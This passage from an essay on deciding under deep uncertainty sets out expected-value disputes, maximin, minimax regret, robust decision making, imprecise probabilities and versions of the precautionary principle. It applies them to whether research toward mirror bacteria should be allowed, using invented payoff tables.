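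William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the expected loss can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also objected that this way of valuing consumption implies that society should pay almost anything to remove an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption, which is fanaticism about harms.

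The example shows why the second condition is doubtful. At y = 10, someone who used to live on $20,000 a year has 91 cents a year. Nobody could survive on that, so a formula that distinguishes between 91 cents and nine cents no longer describes anything real. Weitzman addressed this by setting a minimum level of consumption linked to the value people place on a life. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on the minimum, much as the average of a heavy-tailed loss depends on where an analyst puts the cap.

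Nordhaus is right that the infinite expected loss comes from assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed, but Weitzman's point about uncertain tails holds without it. When analysts estimate a distribution from very little data, treating a single curve as certain can make the worst outcomes look much less likely than the evidence justifies. The theorem still can't give an expected loss for mirror bacteria, finite or infinite, because there are no events to fit.

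### Three reasons for setting a risk aside

People may dismiss a far-fetched danger because they think that its probability is tiny, that there is no evidence for it, or that an equal and opposite risk cancels it out. These reasons are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same decision.

Calling a risk's probability tiny requires positive grounds for a low number. That number must cover the whole period and every laboratory, because a risk can seem small if the estimate covers only one year or one laboratory. A hazard with a described mechanism can meet both requirements. Physicists came close with colliders, where natural collisions and several layers of argument all pointed to safety. Biologists have nothing comparable for mirror bacteria, and even a sceptic who argued that the probability was one in a million would have to allow for the chance that the argument was flawed.

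Lacking evidence for a risk is different from knowing that its probability is tiny, because the probability is unknown. Pascal can fairly walk away from the stranger in the pub, who has given him nothing to examine. The same reason doesn't justify dismissing the risk from mirror bacteria as a whole, because experiments or well-tested chemistry support parts of the argument. Other parts have much less support, but a gap in the evidence for one step doesn't make its probability zero.

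Rethink Priorities accepts that its own defence of rounding down is weakest when the danger is one-sided. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from zero to one in 900 million that a missile would stop an asteroid. Rounding down risks losing the world, while rounding up risks wasting the price of a missile. Where the possible errors are that unequal, the imprecision of the evidence is a poor reason to choose zero. (Whether it is a reason for precaution is a further question.)

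The chance that dropping a pencil causes a disaster cancels out against the chance that holding on to it does, but only because nobody has a reason to think dropping it is more likely to cause one. A described mechanism normally provides such a reason. Researchers have described how making a mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe, but nobody has explained how not making one could.

The good and bad effects of a particular measure against the hazard could still cancel out. Publicising the danger, for instance, might stop a careless laboratory but also give somebody a harmful idea. Both effects have a plausible mechanism, so officials would have to compare their sizes before concluding that they cancel.

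## Choosing when no probability can be agreed

Officials who cannot agree on a probability cannot calculate an expected loss, but they still have to allow or forbid a line of research. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some use no probabilities, and others need only a range or a threshold.

The rules are easiest to compare on one example. The numbers in this table are invented and show how good or bad each outcome would be for society, in arbitrary units.

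| | The research is safe | The research is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 10 | −10,000 |
| Forbid it | 0 | 0 |

### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of allowing the research is −10,000 and the worst outcome of forbidding it is 0, so they forbid it.

Regret is the gap between what people get and what they could have got by choosing differently in the same circumstances. Their regret is 10 if they forbid safe research and 10,000 if they allow dangerous research. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again to forbid the research.

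The two rules give different answers when the benefit is large enough. If safe research were worth 11,000, the greatest regret from forbidding it would also be 11,000, so a regulator using minimax regret would allow it. A regulator using maximin would forbid it however large the benefit was. Neither regulator considers how likely the disaster is, so neither decision would change if the chance were one in a billion. Ignoring the probability is defensible for someone who knows nothing about it, but people usually know something.

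### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that the research is not safe. Allowing it has the same expected value as forbidding it when

$$10(1-p) - 10{,}000\,p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{10}{10{,}010} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Officials then need only judge whether the probability of a disaster is above 0.1%, which is often easier than estimating it. Experts who put it at 1% and 20% disagree twentyfold, but on these numbers they should both vote to forbid the research. A sceptic who thinks the risk is one in a million, but raises the estimate to about one in 1,000 to allow for a flaw in the argument, is almost exactly at the threshold.

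The threshold depends on the ratio of the gain to the loss. If the disaster were 100 times worse, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 100,000. People who disagree about what is at stake will therefore have different thresholds, and the calculation can't show whose is right. The calculation also relies on expected value, so anyone who shares Hansson's view that large, improbable accidents deserve extra weight will want a lower threshold.

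### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more than one uncertain number. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND published a method for making such decisions, called robust decision making. The people involved in a decision list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, how those actions might lead to consequences, and the standards by which they would judge the results. A computer then works out how each plan performs in anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise it and repeat the process. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most scenarios, even if it is not the best in any.

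Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the analysis backwards. They start from a plan and ask what someone would have to believe to prefer a different one. One of their examples is the US government's guarantee to insurers against very large terrorist attacks, which Congress had to renew or drop in 2007. Nobody could reliably predict such attacks. They varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Two government bodies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would pay for none of those losses, but on almost any other assumption about Congress, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

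Researchers could treat the dispute over whether mirror bacteria would invade ecosystems in the same way. They could run both sides' population models across the whole plausible range of how poorly the bacteria feed and how well they escape predators, then map the conditions in which the bacteria spread. They wouldn't have to agree on a probability first. The map would show which measurements matter, but it would leave out any ecological process that none of the models includes.

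The method often favours plans that people can adjust later. In another of Lempert and colleagues' examples, a Californian water agency's plan proved too expensive in nearly 120 of 200 scenarios. Reviewing it every five years and correcting it as needed cut that number to about 30. This works for water because an agency can respond to a growing shortage. For mirror bacteria, Kalra and colleagues argued that watching and adapting would offer little protection, and an adjustable plan would have to start with a ban that officials could lift.

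Robust decision making also leaves hard choices to its users, including how much regret is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, found no guidance on this from the method's designers. In the table, forbidding the research is acceptable in every scenario if the limit on regret is 20, but neither option is if the limit is 5.

Mogensen and Thorstad also suspect that the method uses probabilities implicitly. An analyst who says that a plan succeeds in most scenarios has to decide how to count them. Suppose the analyst tries 1,000 values of p in the example. If the values are evenly spaced between 0 and 10%, allowing the research beats forbidding it in about 1% of cases. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one in a billion to 10%, it does so in about 75%. The analyst has assigned no probabilities, but the choice of spacing has much the same effect. This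 objection seems right to me for any count of scenarios. It has less force against a map of where a plan fails, since readers can apply their own probabilities to it.

### Reasoning with a range of probabilities

A person who has no single probability can use a range instead, which philosophers call imprecise probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to learn from evidence is to update every probability in the range separately. For example, if the probability that the research is unsafe ranges from 0.01% to 1%, and a test gives a result ten times more likely if the research is safe than if it is unsafe, the range falls to about 0.001% to 0.1%.

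Before that test, the expected value of allowing the research is between about 9 and −90. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) compares ways to decide in such cases. Under E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Allowing and forbidding the research are both acceptable by this rule, so it doesn't help people choose between them. Under Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), people choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. They would forbid the research, because forbidding it has an expected value of 0, while allowing it could have one as low as −90.

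Γ-maximin is less rigid than ordinary maximin. If everyone agreed that p was between 0.001% and 0.05%, allowing the research would be worth at least about 5 in expectation, so people using Γ-maximin would allow it. Stewart shows how to combine the two rules by first keeping only the options that are best for at least one probability in the range, then using Γ-maximin to choose among them. This lets people weigh gains against losses first and be cautious only if more than one option remains.

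The user has to supply the ends of the probability range, and under Γ-maximin those ends alone can determine the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this gives extreme probabilities too much influence. If nine experts put p below 0.05% and a tenth insists it could be 1%, the tenth expert's estimate in effect determines the decision.

Setting the range as wide as possible doesn't help, because someone who starts with every possible probability may never learn anything. Vallinder examines this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. However reassuring a test result is, some starting probabilities are high enough to still give 99% after updating, so the range stays as wide as before. A useful range has to exclude some starting probabilities, and people who disagree about the hazard will probably disagree about which to exclude.

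Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never use a range of probabilities. Suppose someone is offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. A person with a wide enough range may turn down each bet and miss out on the $5, while a person with any single probability would want at least one of them. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. For instance, someone who knows that both bets are coming can plan to accept the pair. Elga's argument is a reason not to judge each decision in isolation, but officials can't use it to choose a single probability for a hazard like mirror bacteria.

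### Weak and strong precaution

Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before anyone has established its probability. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this form, partly because it doesn't require action.

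Strong forms of the precautionary principle require action, or put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their potential adverse effects. Hardly any new technology would pass that test. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for versions that demand more than the Rio Declaration but don't forbid everything. UNESCO's committee needed such a version when it recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror life.

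In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed treating precaution as maximin, but only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

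The second condition stops people from using maximin to justify giving up large benefits. Making a mirror bacterium would probably satisfy it, since Adamala and colleagues see little foreseeable benefit in one. Making a mirror ribosome would not satisfy it for someone who expects useful medicines to result, as Zhu does. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that no single rule or formula captures precaution. That may be true of the word "precaution", but the conditions are still a useful check on anyone who wants to use maximin.

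In 2015, the philosopher Daniel Steel added a requirement of proportionality to the precautionary principle, made up of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also rule out the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the consistent precaution with the smallest drawbacks. By the efficiency test, a ban on making mirror organisms is better than a ban on all mirror molecules if both would prevent the organisms equally well.

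Cass Sunstein, who described probability neglect, is one of the best-known critics of strong precaution, but he accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. He thinks that when regulators can't assign a probability to a catastrophe, it can make sense for them to take special measures against it, as long as they consider what the measures cost and whether the measures create catastrophic risks of their own.

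### Why ruin might need a separate rule

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong version of the principle, but would apply it only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, such as the end of humanity or of all life. They call this ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

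They give three main reasons for a separate rule. The first is that small risks of ruin accumulate until ruin is almost certain. Anyone who accepts such a risk once could accept it again for the same reason, so they want people to treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable". The second is that evidence of ruin would arrive too late to help. The third is that the harm is effectively infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it.

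The argument from accumulation holds for activities that people repeat at a constant risk, such as handling dangerous organisms in many laboratories for decades. It doesn't apply to a single decision, or to a risk that falls fast enough. If a risk began at one in 10,000 and halved with each exposure, the total risk would stay below two in 10,000, however many exposures there were.

Treating the harm as infinite causes worse problems. It amounts to fanaticism about harms, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin would outweigh any benefit. It also gives no way to choose between two options that both risk ruin. If one option has a 10% chance of ruin and the other has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss is infinite for both, though anyone would prefer the second. Officials who want to guard against ruin need to treat it as a very large but finite loss, or use a rule that minimises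 the probability of ruin before considering anything else.

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, whose harms are local and better understood. When people cite a good safety record, they reply that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. But they also rely on a long record when they say that nature has survived trillions of small variations. Plants and bacteria have long exchanged genes in nature too, although Taleb and colleagues object that natural selection tested those transfers slowly and locally. Mirror bacteria fit their principle much better than modified crops do, because nothing like them has ever gone through natural selection.

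### When forbidding also has a worst case

The most common objection to strong precaution is that it forbids both action and inaction. Research on a dangerous organism might cause a disaster, but it might also lead to a vaccine or another defence that people will need. The table below also uses invented numbers. It adds a disaster that starts elsewhere, such as in nature or another country's laboratory, and that the research would make less severe.

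| | No disaster | The research causes a disaster | A disaster comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 10 | −10,000 | −3,000 |
| Forbid it | 0 | 0 | −12,000 |

Maximin now favours allowing the research, because the worst outcome is −10,000, compared with −12,000 for forbidding it. Minimax regret still favours forbidding it, because the greatest regret is 9,000, compared with 10,000 for allowing it. Two cautious regulators using different rules would therefore make opposite decisions. The maximin regulator would switch back to forbidding the research if the last loss were 9,500 instead of 12,000, and nobody can estimate such losses that precisely. Someone who applied a strong precautionary principle to each option separately would have to reject both.

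The break-even calculation changes too, but it still gives a threshold. If c is the chance of a disaster from elsewhere, allowing the research is worthwhile as long as its own chance of causing a disaster is below about 0.1% + 0.9c. When c is 1%, the threshold is about 1%, ten times what it was before. Officials then have to compare two probabilities. Relative judgements like this are sometimes easier than absolute ones, as Gryphon Scientific found with modified viruses.

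One reply from defenders of precaution is Steel's consistency condition, which rules out a ban that would itself create a comparable danger but doesn't say what to do if every option fails it. Another comes from Taleb and colleagues, who prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, because interventions in complex systems have side effects nobody foresees. They would therefore favour not making a mirror bacterium over engineering a predator to hunt one.

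Influenza research fits the second table, since natural pandemics happen and supporters of the bird flu experiments expected the experiments to help people prepare. Mirror bacteria are closer to the first table, because they will not arise naturally and researchers can study immunity and antibiotics without building one. The second table would apply if another country seemed likely to make mirror bacteria, or if officials drew a ban so broadly that it stopped work on defences.

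### Lost benefits and far-fetched stories

Another objection is that precaution ignores lost benefits. Plain maximin does, because a regulator following it would give up any benefit to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Gardiner's and Steel's versions of precaution take lost benefits into account.

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal version of the objection, arguing that the precautionary principle is incoherent because it conflicts with other reasonable principles of choice. Some defenders replied that his proofs assumed people could compare all outcomes, including fatal ones with non-fatal ones. Steel replied that nobody can say, except arbitrarily, how much extra benefit would exactly offset a higher chance of catastrophe.

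Stewart shows that a conflict remains without those assumptions. One of his results concerns a rule that always rejects an option if its chance of catastrophe is sufficiently higher than the alternative's and neither chance is negligible. This rule is inconsistent with accepting even one such option. The contradiction follows almost immediately, so the result does more to clarify a choice than to refute precaution. People must decide whether benefits can ever justify a substantially higher risk of catastrophe.

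A third objection is that any story can trigger the precautionary principle. Someone might claim that scratching one's nose could set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. Taleb and colleagues answer that the world has survived trillions of disturbances of that size. Hopster observes that everyone working on the principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. People still have to decide what counts as realistic. A reasonable minimum is a described mechanism with some tested parts. The warning about mirror bacteria meets that standard, but so did the warning about polywater, which was false.

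### The value of waiting

Waiting is often the natural compromise when people disagree, and it can be worth more than it seems. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why, using the example of an owner deciding whether to develop a piece of natural land. Development can't be undone, so the owner keeps the choice open by waiting. If the owner expects to learn more about the costs and benefits, keeping that choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

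In the first table, suppose p is 0.05%, half the break-even probability. Allowing the research now is worth about 5 in expectation, so it looks better than forbidding it. But suppose a few years' delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, and a harmless test would meanwhile show for certain whether the research was safe. Waiting for the result would be worth 0.9995 × 9, or about 9, so even people who think the risk is below the threshold would do better to wait. If they learned nothing in those years, waiting would be worth only about 4, and they would do better to go ahead at once.

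Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. The usual advice to gather more evidence is hard to follow with mirror bacteria because the decisive experiment would be to make one and see how it fared, which would create the hazard. A sealed laboratory would reduce the risk but not remove it, and the organism's behaviour there could not establish how it would behave in soil or the sea.

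Indirect tests on components can still be worth waiting for if a result could change the decision. To get below the 0.1% threshold, an official who puts p at 0.5% would need a reassuring result that is about five times more likely if the research is safe than if it is not. An official who starts at 5% would need a result that is about 53 times more likely if the research is safe. The same result could therefore persuade the first official to allow the research but not the second.

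Lean and colleagues point out that Adamala and colleagues' recommendations go beyond ordinary precautionary rules, because they would restrict particular routes to mirror life before anyone can make it. These restrictions sacrifice little while nobody is trying to make mirror life, and officials can reverse them. But if no indirect test can ever be convincing enough to lift a temporary ban, the ban becomes permanent. Officials who expect that should weigh the risk against everything the research might have produced, rather than against a few years' delay.
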